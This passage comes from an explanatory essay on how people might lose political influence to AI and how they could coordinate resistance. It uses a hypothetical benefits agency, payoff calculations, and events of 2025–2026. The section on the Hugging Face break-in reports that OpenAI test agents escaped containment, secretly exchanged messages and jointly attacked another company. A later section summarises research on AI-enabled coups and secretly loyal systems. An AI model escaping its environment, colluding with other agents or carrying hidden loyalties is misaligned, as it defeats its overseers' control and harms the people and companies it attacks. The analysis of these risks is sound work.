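| 6 | Has software answer first appeals | Appeals take an hour | A second person who might disagree with the first |
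| 8 | Stops replacing caseworkers who leave | Taxpayers save money | Staff who could run the agency without the software |
| 10 | Has software draft the eligibility rules, which the minister signs | The rules contain fewer mistakes | Most of the minister's say over the rules |

In year 4, an official who works an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each claim. She may refuse to sign, but she would need a reason, and she has too little time to look for one.

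This can happen without anyone at the agency wanting it. The first piece of software is an ordinary purchase, and signing in bulk gets money to people who are behind on their rent. By year 8 the agency might struggle to recruit caseworkers, because young people expected software to take those jobs and trained for something else. Kulveit and colleagues call this *anticipatory disinvestment*. People and firms stop building a skill because they expect automation, which makes automation harder to avoid.

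Giovanola (2026) writes in *AI and Democratic Citizenship* that this kind of erosion "appears as convenience, efficiency, and security". Institutions keep their formal authority while losing control over the decisions they make in the public's name. The minister is in this position by year 10, when she can still reject a draft rule but depends on the software to predict its effects.

### Someone to deter, and something to object to

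At least in a single agency, there is somebody to deter. The minister who signs the contracts is easy to identify, and she would probably stop if she expected to lose her seat over them. Giovanola stresses that people, including developers, officials and governments, make these choices, and that other people can interrupt them at any stage.

This becomes harder as more organisations do the same thing. If the minister resigns, her successor inherits the backlog and the budget. Hospitals, banks and foreign governments are making similar purchases, each under pressure from the others. Citizens can threaten any one of these managers, but the rest will carry on.

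Some of the influence has also gone to the company that supplied the software. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, points out that a government that buys an AI system also gets the developer's views on which requests to refuse and how to frame a policy question. A government that loses access to computer chips knows that somebody is coercing it, but it may not notice the developer's influence.

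People can also unite against the wrong culprit. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, suggests that whom the public blames for a company's layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. A scapegoat might be enough to get people to protest. But punishing a company for layoffs that had other causes would not deter companies that are replacing people with AI.

The agency's table lists six dates, but claimants didn't clearly lose the right to a human decision on any of them. The largest change was in how long an official spends on a file, which claimants can't see and the law doesn't mention. An opponent could campaign against any of the six steps, but would have trouble explaining why that one mattered more than the step before it.

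Claimants also experience the change separately. Someone whom the agency wrongly refuses in year 7 gets a letter at home and, like Fearon's citizen, sees only her own loss. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give three reasons why she would find it hard to learn more. The software's explanation may not match how it reached its decision. There are too many decisions for courts or auditors to review one by one. And the company may treat the details as a trade secret, whereas a court can question a human official under oath.

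Victims could be equally angry without hearing about one another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) predicts that officials will defend their procedures as trust declines, while citizens give up or resist in scattered ways. We would expect roughly this pattern if many people were willing to join a protest but didn't know that others were too.

AI could also help affected people find each other. An advice charity with 5,000 refusal letters could use software to search them for a pattern in an afternoon, then publish any it finds. Giovanola lists tools that already help people in the United States apply for food benefits or navigate immigration procedures, and notes that unions can use AI to tell members about their rights. Charities and unions are the kind of organised group that Fearon thought could turn private losses into public ones.

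The same tools may make individual complaints less useful. After the 2020 election in the United States, activists without advanced AI sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff away from running elections. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect AI to make such floods much easier to produce. As the last calculation on small steps showed, small violations are worth resisting only if resistance is easy, but resistance also has to have some effect. If anyone can write a good letter of complaint in a minute, one person can send a thousand under different names, and officials have less reason to believe any of them.

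### Many of the people who lose also gain

Even if the table were posted publicly and everyone read it, people might still disagree about whether the agency had done anything wrong. A claimant once turned away by a prejudiced official may trust the software more. A lawyer may think 72 seconds is enough for a decision if the recommendation is usually right.

A more basic reason to expect disagreement is that the agency's early steps probably raise people's total income, since claimants get their money sooner and taxpayers pay less. A transgression in Weingast's game takes something from a citizen immediately, and with Cason and Mui's payoffs, divide-and-conquer lowers the players' total from 22 to 19. The agency's steps instead reduce people's ability to resist a later transgression, which doesn't affect anyone's income until a government takes advantage of it.

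The caseworkers are an exception because they lose their jobs. They are likely to object early and alone. Claimants who have just started getting answers within a day have little reason to support a strike that would bring back the six-week wait. This divides the two groups much as a deliberate divide-and-conquer strategy would, even if nobody planned it.

Jedlička expects a similar split across society. He imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of people whose living depends on the AI industry, opposed by groups that AI has put out of work or shut out of decisions. If the blocs were this distinct, people in the second would at least know who else belonged to it.

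In the benefits agency example, most people both gain and lose. A nurse who claims housing support gets a quicker answer and pays slightly less tax, but has slightly less say over the rules. She would have to give up those gains to resist. She is harder to recruit than a Tory who had taken over a Whig's office, because he might come to see that he had profited from an injustice, while she has taken nothing from anyone.

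### What people can withhold

In year 2, a strike by the caseworkers would stop benefit payments within days, and the minister would have to negotiate. In year 8 she could probably ignore it, because the software would keep working and she would need only a few people to sign.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about democracy as a whole. They draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that states became more responsive to their people partly because they needed them for taxes, labour and war. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers paid for schools and extended political rights. Kulveit and colleagues also mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. Other factors, including large protest movements and the end of the Cold War, also pushed both countries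 towards democracy, so these cases support the argument only weakly.

In the past, citizens who lost power in one area could often push back through another. If the rich captured a parliament, a new movement or the threat of unrest could force concessions, and a government with a stronger army still needed people to work. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into economic, ideological, military and political sources, and argue that AI is unusual because it could weaken citizens in all four at once.

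Their evidence is uneven. They cite research showing that automation has increasingly displaced workers since the 1980s, and studies of how surveillance lets governments suppress dissent more cheaply, but they describe autonomous weapons as still largely in development. An army of machines would still need people to supply and repair it, but far fewer people than a conscript army, so fewer could carry out orders half-heartedly, as some soldiers did in Seoul.

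Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a related argument about national power in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Wealth and population used to determine much of a state's influence, but access to advanced chips may come to matter more because AI systems can turn capital into labour. A government that saw its strength this way would have less reason to care whether its people were content.

Oil states are the usual evidence for what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' money. Most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman are not poor by world standards. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing the use of AI, is wrong to group these two countries with Venezuela as places where most people live in abject poverty because their governments depend on oil revenue. Saudi Arabia and Oman are closer to the early stage of gradual disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but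 have little political influence.

Political scientists also disagree about how far oil is to blame. Norway found oil in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy, and has remained one. Institutions that exist before the money arrives may therefore survive it, which gives some support to a recommendation in *Position* that governments pass a tax on AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. However, an economy that hardly needed human labour would test those institutions much more severely than oil tested Norway's.

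No state can do without people altogether. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect governments to depend less on ordinary citizens and more on whoever controls the leading AI systems. So a few engineers and executives could gain leverage as nurses and caseworkers lose it. Those engineers and executives could refuse to cooperate with a government that broke the rules, but they would also be among its main beneficiaries.

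### When resisting stops being worthwhile

In the earlier calculations, a joint challenge always succeeded. The calculation below, which is this reference's own, lets it fail. Suppose it succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the citizen suffers the later losses anyway. Suppose also that the ruler withdraws his gift from anyone who challenges him. Then a beneficiary who expects the others to join should challenge if

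*p* × δ*s*/(1 − δ) > *g* + *c*.

The left side is the value today of the losses she would prevent, multiplied by her chance of preventing them. The right side is her gift plus the cost of challenging. With a δ of 0.9, losing *s* in every later period is as bad as losing 9*s* today. For the full seizure in Cason and Mui's game, *s* is 6, *g* is 1 and *c* is 1, so she compares 54*p* with 2 and should challenge if *p* is above about 4 per cent. For a step one-twelfth as large, *s* is 0.5, *g* is 1/12 and *c* is still 1, so she compares 4.5*p* with 1.08 and should challenge if *p* is above about 24 per cent.

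The table adds other step sizes, and a second column in which the burden of challenging is three times as large, for example because cameras make protesters easier to identify.

| What she might resist | Chance of success she needs if *c* = 1 | Chance of success she needs if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A seizure of 6 | 4% | 7% |
| A step of 1 | 13% | 35% |
| A step of 0.5 | 24% | 69% |
| A step of 0.1 | Not worth it even if certain to succeed | Not worth it even if certain to succeed |
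| A step of 0.5 that she expects to lead to a loss of 6 | 2% | 6% |

These percentages assume that the others will join her. If she thinks there is only an even chance that they will, and that she would fail alone, the chance of success with them must be twice as high. For a step of 0.5, that is 48 per cent.

Now suppose that citizens' leverage declines. A joint challenge would succeed 60 per cent of the time today, but that chance falls by five percentage points a year as the government comes to need its citizens less. The government also takes a step of 0.5 every year. In year 7 the chance of success is 25 per cent, so resisting that year's step is just worthwhile, but in year 8 it no longer is. By year 12 the steps add up to a loss of 6. If citizens had agreed to rise up only at the twelfth step, they could all see it, agree that it was a violation and be willing to act, but a challenge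 would have no chance of succeeding. If they had agreed to act at the fifth step, their chance would have been 35 per cent.

As *p* falls, the ruler stops being deterred even sooner. With the laboratory payoffs, taking from one citizen becomes worthwhile for him again when *p* is below a quarter, and taking from both when it is below a half. At 10 per cent, citizens would still be right to resist a large seizure, but he would go ahead anyway, and they would have to fight, at bad odds, for limits he used to respect without a fight. A real ruler who could lose his office or his life would be more cautious, so the true thresholds may be lower.

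The numbers are made up, and real leverage will not fall in a straight line. It could even rise for a while if the remaining human workers were hard to replace. But the calculation shows that a clear line is useful only if people reach it while they can still win. It also shows that someone who expects the full loss has good reason to resist an early step, even if resistance is very unlikely to succeed. She needs to convince others that the full loss is coming, when most of what they have seen is better service.

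### How much people have delegated so far

There are few good figures on how much economic choice people have delegated to AI. Kulveit and colleagues judged in early 2025 that people had delegated only a little, to systems that recommend products, trade shares and organise deliveries. They gave no measurement, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

Many of the public services that Giovanola describes in 2026 use AI for advice and summaries. Estonia's virtual assistant, Bürokratt, answers questions about public services and passes people to an official when it can't help. Helsinki used AI to summarise more than 70,000 responses from young people about the city's budget. Cambridge City Council used it to analyse comments on a design code and halved the time staff spent on them. Humans made the decisions in these cases, and the summaries probably let officials consider comments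 they would otherwise have skimmed. But an official who reads only the summary can't consider anything the software left out, so even advice involves some delegation.

In other areas, software has had more direct power for years. Credit scores affect who gets a loan, and governments use predictive systems in policing, border control and welfare. Giovanola cites research showing that such systems can repeat old discrimination while looking objective.

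Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on significant decisions that machines make without human involvement. People must still be able to contest these decisions and ask for a human to intervene, and stricter limits apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health records.

Citizens still seem to have most of their leverage. Pay for labour is a large part of rich countries' economies, and governments still need human officials, taxpayers and soldiers. If the argument about leverage is right, now is a good time to draw a line, but people currently have little reason to think they need one.

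Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. A benefits agency could similarly publish how long officials spend on each file and how many of the software's recommendations they reject. But if officials reject one recommendation in a thousand, they may have stopped checking, or the software may be very good. The agency could find out which by adding deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the officials catch.

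### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička thinks scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens people's livelihoods. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse and neglect feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, political movements and new laws. He expects different countries to take different paths, because the European Union, the United States and China have very different institutions, and he doubts that disempowerment would be uniform or permanent.

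Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to stay passive. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Unions have already bargained over AI, and a few protesters have gone on hunger strike to stop the most advanced AI research. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise, but he admits that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

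But a group can resist a clear harm without others joining it. The Luddites had a clear grievance and acted on it, and the government sent troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death. People who bought cheaper cloth did not come to their aid, so in Weingast's terms the Luddites challenged alone. Hollywood writers did better in 2023, when they won limits on studios' use of AI after a 148-day strike, but the studios still needed their scripts. Both cases fit the argument about leverage, and they suggest that workers need to resist before their employer can manage without them.

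Jedlička's idea of a *social singularity*, an abrupt social upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, could matter more. This upheaval could come before the AI itself. If enough people came to expect the full loss of influence, they would have reason to resist small steps, as in the last row of the table. However, Jedlička also describes experts and the public as deeply divided over what AI will do, which makes it hard for people to be sure that others share their fears.

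Competition, law and elections may not be enough to correct the process. Competition can help where people have a choice. A bank that keeps human staff may attract customers who want them, but nobody can take a benefits claim to a rival agency. Kulveit and colleagues add that powerful institutions don't always check each other in the public's interest. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence laws and public attitudes.

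The law can cover more cases than the table suggests. EU law generally gives people a right not to face serious decisions that a machine makes alone. In 2023 the EU's top court held that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. By that reasoning, an official's 72 seconds might not be enough for the agency's decisions to count as human. But national law can authorise automated decisions if it includes safeguards, so a government could probably automate benefits decisions legally.

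Elections seem more promising, because voters don't have to agree on which step was the violation. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democratic institutions to keep the power of AI in check, because elections have always coexisted with great inequalities of power and wealth. That conclusion is too strong, since those inequalities show that elections leave a lot uncorrected, not that they correct nothing. Hungarian voters, for example, removed a government that had spent sixteen years entrenching itself.

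There are better reasons for doubt. Every party may prefer the cheaper agency, in which case none would offer voters the alternative. A party that did win on a promise of human caseworkers might find none to hire. Elections also depend on the threat of rebellion, because the ruler in Fearon's model accepts defeat only out of fear of one. If a rebellion would be unlikely to succeed, he has less reason to respect the result, even though everybody can see the election date and the vote count.

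Finally, the change may be an improvement that people have freely chosen. We already leave many decisions to doctors, accountants and autopilots, and few of us feel oppressed by this. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) argues that AI could strengthen self-government, because the main obstacle has always been the time it takes. Athenian democracy worked, to the extent it did, because citizens had time for it, and AI could free modern citizens from much of their work. Protest is also less risky for people with no job to lose. But Athens needed its poorer citizens to row its warships, so they had leverage as well as time. And citizens who lived on a state income could lose that income if they protested.

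If people understand what they are giving up and still prefer the faster agency, there is no transgression and nothing to coordinate against. Their consent is less convincing if the losses fall on others, since they can't really consent on other people's behalf. Each person who accepts the quicker service makes the caseworkers a little easier to replace, which slightly reduces everyone's ability to act against a bad government later.

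Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. By this standard, the agency is probably still safe in year 4, when the minister could give caseworkers fewer files and more time. By year 10 she would first have to train a new workforce, and rely on the software to pay people in the meantime. Claimants who welcomed the faster service in year 4 had not agreed to this dependence, but it is hard to say in which year they should have objected.

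## Events that might serve as a shared violation

Although no single year stood out as the time for the agency's claimants to object, a particular day might have. Suppose the software stopped every payment in one city just before Christmas, or the minister resigned and the government let the software run her department. Everyone would hear about either event at once. A loss of influence that is gradual overall could still include events that lead people to object together.

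Events that could serve as a shared violation seem likely. As software does more of a country's work, it has more chances to fail in public, and politicians like to announce new initiatives. A government that needs fewer people to carry out its orders is also easier to seize. The event doesn't have to be large, as the Hungarian pardon in 2024 showed.

An event can also change what people expect. In the earlier arithmetic, a fairly impatient citizen had reason to resist even a small step once she saw about a 16 per cent chance that the full loss would follow. If she starts at 5 per cent, then by Bayes' rule an event will bring her to 16 per cent only if it is about three and a half times as likely when the full loss is coming as when it isn't. (This calculation is this reference's own.) An event that is equally likely in both cases should leave her at 5 per cent, even if it frightens her.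 She also has to expect others to draw the same conclusion.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and data for millions of developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it had happened during one of its own tests. The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They opened five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no damage to the other models and data it hosts.

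METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the records were incomplete and that METR had used other AI agents to help read them.

The break-in was very public. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, discussed it on American national television within three weeks. But much of what led up to it was private. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. California later alleged in a complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but told investigators about more than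 80. These cases were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. If the claim is right, people outside the company had no chance to object to most of the cases.

Almost everyone agreed that the agents should not have broken into another company, which would be a crime if a person did it, but people disagreed about what the break-in meant. Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Senator Josh Hawley cited recent warnings about existential risk when he began investigating OpenAI. Delangue, whose company was breached, said in November that the probability of AI causing an existential catastrophe was "close to zero", and argued for making models more open.

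The break-in also differs from gradual disempowerment because OpenAI's agents did something that OpenAI had tried to prevent, whereas the software in the benefits agency does what the minister bought it to do. Better security might have stopped the agents, but it would not give claimants back an official who reads their files. Such break-ins could happen whether or not people were losing their influence over government, so the event probably falls well short of the ratio of three and a half. The break-in might still slow disempowerment if it made ministers more cautious about buying AI.

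### Who acted afterwards

The first large group to act in public was employees of the leading AI companies. On 28 July, 1,134 of them published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. A few days later, the software developer Simon Willison gave the number of signers as 1,324.

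Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Signing anonymously is a little like voting in Fearon's model, because a nervous engineer can add to a total that all her colleagues see without telling her employer what she thinks.

AI companies need these engineers, so they have leverage that most citizens lack. But they used the letter to ask Washington to make it possible for all the companies to slow down, which hardly challenged their employers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

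Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. If that is right, a shared signal would not be enough to make the companies slow down, because each would gain by racing ahead while the others held back. If each company would rather slow down as long as the others did, the situation is a stag hunt, and reliable information about one another might be enough. It is hard to tell which is true, because a company that never intended to slow down could also say it was only waiting for the others.

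We can't be sure how much the break-in had to do with the letter, which appeared only twelve days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The letter opens with the automation of AI research, and its signers ask for "the option to buy time" to deal with risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece 2026). The break-in may have persuaded more people to sign a letter that others would have written anyway. The demand bears more directly on human influence than a demand for better security would, because it concerns whether people can still choose the speed of development. But it does not cover how much of their work governments and companies hand over to machines.

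The companies also paused some of their own work. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. In September, after further incidents, it paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Each company set the terms of its own pause and could end it without outside approval.

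Politicians mostly responded by asking for information. Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reports that Senator Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, and said the company was reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate inquiries by members of both parties. The parties have agreed more about this incident than about most of Trump's actions, perhaps because neither party's voters stood to gain from the break-in.

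On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading people about how safely it develops and tests its models, and of creating a public nuisance. In California law, a public nuisance is something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves.

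Bonta rejected "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blamed a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI company had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The case raises the earlier difficulty about whom to deter. A lawsuit can't deter 700 software agents, but OpenAI's executives can expect to lose money if they lose the case. It is less clear whether that would restrain the rest of the industry.

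### What the public asked for

Many people already agree on the general principle that AI should stay under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in an October poll, about eight in ten Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure this. In the same poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans.

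People who agree on a principle may still disagree about particular acts, as in Bright Line Watch's surveys, and the AI poll didn't ask about any particular acts. One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take his job, doubted that he could do anything to control the outcome. If many others feel this way, even a violation that everyone recognised might not prompt them to act.

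On 20 October, protesters across the United States walked out of schools and workplaces to demand a freeze on AI. The slogan on the organisers' page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, comes close to describing the loss of human influence, calling for "the people to determine the future of AI" rather than technology executives. Eighteen groups joined as partners, including a nurses' union, climate campaigners and the Women's March. The organisers expected protests at more than 50 locations.

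Their local demands varied widely. In Denver, the organiser wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres, while a student who organised the walkout in nearby Golden was mainly worried about the climate (Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*). Students at Florida A&M University protested against surveillance (WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*). In Boston, the president of a teachers' union asked for "educators, not ed-tech" (Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026)).

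A fixed date and a crude demand helped these people to turn up together, much as an even split helped Schelling's subjects to coordinate. But their different reasons make them easier to divide. If Colorado restricted data centres, the organiser in Denver might be satisfied and stop protesting, and the students in Florida would lose an ally without gaining anything.

Protests aimed more directly at advanced AI have been small. About 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco on 14 November to ask for a treaty between the United States and China that would ban AI more capable than humans, according to enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race*. A week later, hundreds marched to Downing Street in a protest organised by Pause AI UK. One marcher called for a halt to training the largest systems and said this was separate from concerns about cyber security (Yeni Şafak's *London protesters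 demand pause on advanced AI*). One placard read "Don't let AI decide your future" (News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns*, 2026). More than 300 people had joined a similar march in February, five months before the break-in, so the break-in doesn't seem to have increased turnout in London much.

The conservative writer Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, dismissed the September protests as artificial. The polls suggest that worry about AI is real and widespread. Her case about the crowds is stronger, since a few hundred marchers in a city of nine million don't show that many people are ready to act.

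### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that software called Diella would join his government as a minister. It appeared on screens as a woman in traditional dress. Rama said it would oversee public tenders and make them "100% incorruptible". Many Albanians had reason to want this, since the mayor of the capital, a former close associate of Rama, was in detention on suspicion of corruption in awarding contracts.

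Rama did not legally appoint a machine as minister, although the announcement looks like an ideal shared violation, with a known date, a named official and a simple question about whether a machine can hold the office. President Bajram Begaj's decree approving the 16-member cabinet left Diella out, and its second article made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", as DW reported, so a human still legally held the power. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* nevertheless described the decrees as creating a virtual ministry led by an AI minister, which is probably how most people understood them.

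Sali Berisha, a former prime minister who leads the opposition, immediately called Diella unconstitutional and a bid for attention. He asked, "Who will control Diella?" and promised to go to the Constitutional Court (Channels TV). As of December 2026, the court does not seem to have ruled on Diella.

Berisha's question was mainly about Rama's power. European Western Balkans (2025) made a similar criticism, describing the minister as an extension of a controlling leader's style in a country that has come to resemble a single-party state. If Rama controls the software that judges tenders, he has gained influence over them while appearing to give it up. This is executive aggrandizement, which the opposition already had the terms to criticize. Berisha was not an ideal person to make this criticism, because he faces corruption accusations and would benefit if Rama fell.

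By 2026 the story had shifted to lawsuits and corruption investigations involving Diella's creators, according to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up*. Albanians who had hoped for clean tenders now had a familiar reason to be angry that had little to do with whether machines should govern.

Albania is a single case, but it suggests that the visibility of a transfer of power may be a poor guide to its size. Rama had an incentive to stage the appointment because its novelty brought him worldwide attention. The benefits agency official who raised the number of files to 400 a day had no such incentive, although her decision did far more to change who judged people's claims.

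### A seizure of power with AI's help

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar study a more dangerous event, a coup carried out with AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks. They think the most likely culprits are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

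They too start from the leverage that staff have, since even dictators now need people who can refuse orders. AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system while developing it. Or a few people could have sole access to the most dangerous capabilities.

Davidson distinguishes three routes to power in an interview (Wiblin 2025, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*). The second and third columns below give this report's own assessment of each route.

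| Route | What citizens would probably see | Whom they could blame |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody turns the armed forces' AI systems against the government | An attack on a particular day | Whoever gave the orders, if they could identify him |
| A private group builds its own AI-controlled force | Perhaps nothing until the group used it | The group's leaders |
| An elected leader uses AI to dismantle checks on his power | A series of laws, purchases and appointments | The leader, though his supporters would defend most steps |

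The first two routes would end in a clear violation. If machines surrounded a parliament, people who disagreed about other things could still agree that someone had broken the rules. The third would resemble Hungary's case, and citizens would have some of the same trouble identifying a step to resist.

Agreement among citizens might not help much by then. Soldiers in Seoul helped the crowd by carrying out their orders half-heartedly, but machines might carry out orders in full. If that cut the chance of a successful joint challenge from 60 to 10 per cent, the ruler in the earlier calculations would go ahead with the violation instead of holding back, even though it would be just as clear.

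Secret loyalties create a different problem because the transgression happens when somebody tampers with a system during development, perhaps years before he uses it, and nobody outside the project sees it. Even when he acts, he might blame a malfunction, which many people would find believable after July 2026. People unsure whether they were watching a coup or an accident might wait for more information.

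If citizens resisted and won, they would probably demand the removal of the people who had seized power, but the usurpers' successors could still have an army of machines that needed no human soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario does not require anyone to seize power, so defeating a usurper would not necessarily end it.

An earlier act might be a better occasion to resist. For example, if a president ordered that the army's AI systems obey only him, he would be just as easy to identify, and he would still need many human soldiers and officials. But he might keep the order secret, and his lawyers could describe it as an ordinary change to the chain of command.

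### Whether events distract from erosion

Someone who worries mainly about gradual disempowerment might wish these events attracted less attention. A break-in gives officials a problem they know how to work on. OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. If these measures succeed, people may conclude that AI is under control, and ministries may delegate more to systems that now seem safer. Under Grillo and Prato's theory of relief, a company could even gain credit for pulling back after frightening people.

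The official responses so far give this worry some support. Hawley asked about a company's conduct during a test, and Bonta sued over safety and misleading statements. Neither tried to limit how many decisions a government or company may hand over to software that works as intended.

The public seems less distracted. In October, roughly eight in ten Americans wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. If fear of runaway agents had pushed out other concerns, we would expect less support for protecting workers than for controlling AI. But the poll has no comparable figures from before July, so concern about workers may have fallen from a higher level.

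Events can also bring people together over a wider grievance. The Hungarian pardon had nothing to do with judges' retirement ages or the electoral map, yet people who turned against Fidesz over it helped to remove the government that had changed both. They could vote for Magyar's party in an election two years later. Americans alarmed by the break-in had an election within four months, but the October poll found that few people thought either major party was better at handling AI. The AI issue that became prominent in major races was data centres, where neighbours can object to the same building.

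## How a bright line could be designed

A ministry's growing dependence on software is less visible than a data centre, so people who want a clear moment to object may have to agree on one in advance.

Hadfield and Weingast modeled what such an agreement needs. A seller deals repeatedly with two buyers, each with her own private idea of what counts as cheating. A buyer who feels cheated can only stop buying for one period, which won't deter the seller unless the other buyer does the same. So each buyer has to decide whether to join a boycott over something that happened to the other one, and that she might not consider cheating.

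The two buyers can manage this if an institution publicly sorts acts into breaches and non-breaches, and each buyer knows the other consults it too. Hadfield and Weingast call it a *classification institution*. It could be a court or a single person, and it doesn't need police. Medieval Iceland had no central force to enforce its laws, but its Law Speaker could settle what the law was.

A buyer gives something up by joining a boycott, so she will join only if the public list of breaches covers the things she minds often enough to make joining worthwhile. If the list serves only one of the two buyers, the other will stay out and the seller can cheat both. Hadfield and Weingast call this requirement *universality*, although the list only has to serve the people whose help the boycott needs.

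Suppose the caseworkers and claimants of the benefits agency wanted to agree on a line. A ban on all automated decisions would protect the caseworkers' jobs, but claimants would go back to waiting six weeks. If the ban covered only refusals, so that the agency couldn't refuse a claim until an official had considered it, claimants would keep their quick payments, and anyone refused would have a person to argue with. This would save fewer jobs, but the caseworkers would have the claimants' support.

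The institution also has to be predictable. A buyer gives something up today in return for protection later, so she needs to know that the list will still apply next year and that nobody can bribe the person who interprets it. Because no list covers every case in advance, she needs general principles that she can apply to new cases, and a chance to present her evidence and hear the reasons for a ruling. She must also expect the other buyer and the seller to predict the same ruling she does, which leaves much less room for doubt than if she were acting alone.

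Hadfield and Weingast accept that some communities cannot reach this kind of order, because people's views may be too far apart, the institution may be corrupt, or the transactions may be too complicated to classify consistently. The last problem is the most worrying for AI, because two experts could study the same software closely and still disagree about whether it or the official made a decision. A line would probably have to refer to something simpler than how the software works.

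### Why people might follow a written line

In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000), the legal scholar Richard McAdams argued that a law can change what people do even if nobody expects punishment, because it changes what they expect of one another. He imagines two people who lose each other in a town and both read the local paper. If that morning's front page had a story about one possible meeting place, they would probably both go there, although nobody wrote the story to help them meet.

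He cites two experiments. In one, pairs of players had to pick the same option out of three, and a suggestion from the experimenters raised their success rate from 40 to 98 per cent. In the other, groups of four faced a similar task, and their success rate rose from 17.8 to 78.9 per cent when one randomly chosen player could tell the others what he might do.

The players in those games had no reason to prefer different outcomes. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2003) had people play a game in which each player wants the other to give way, but both do badly if neither does. Messages that named one outcome tended to produce it, even when players knew a random device had picked the message. A message from a person had a significantly stronger effect than one from the device only when that person had earned the role.

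These results are encouraging because they suggest that whoever writes a line need not be especially wise or popular. But such a message works because people learn from it what others will do, and Weingast's beneficiary does better by keeping her gift whatever others do, at least if the game is played once. A written line can help her only if she already has something to gain from a joint challenge.

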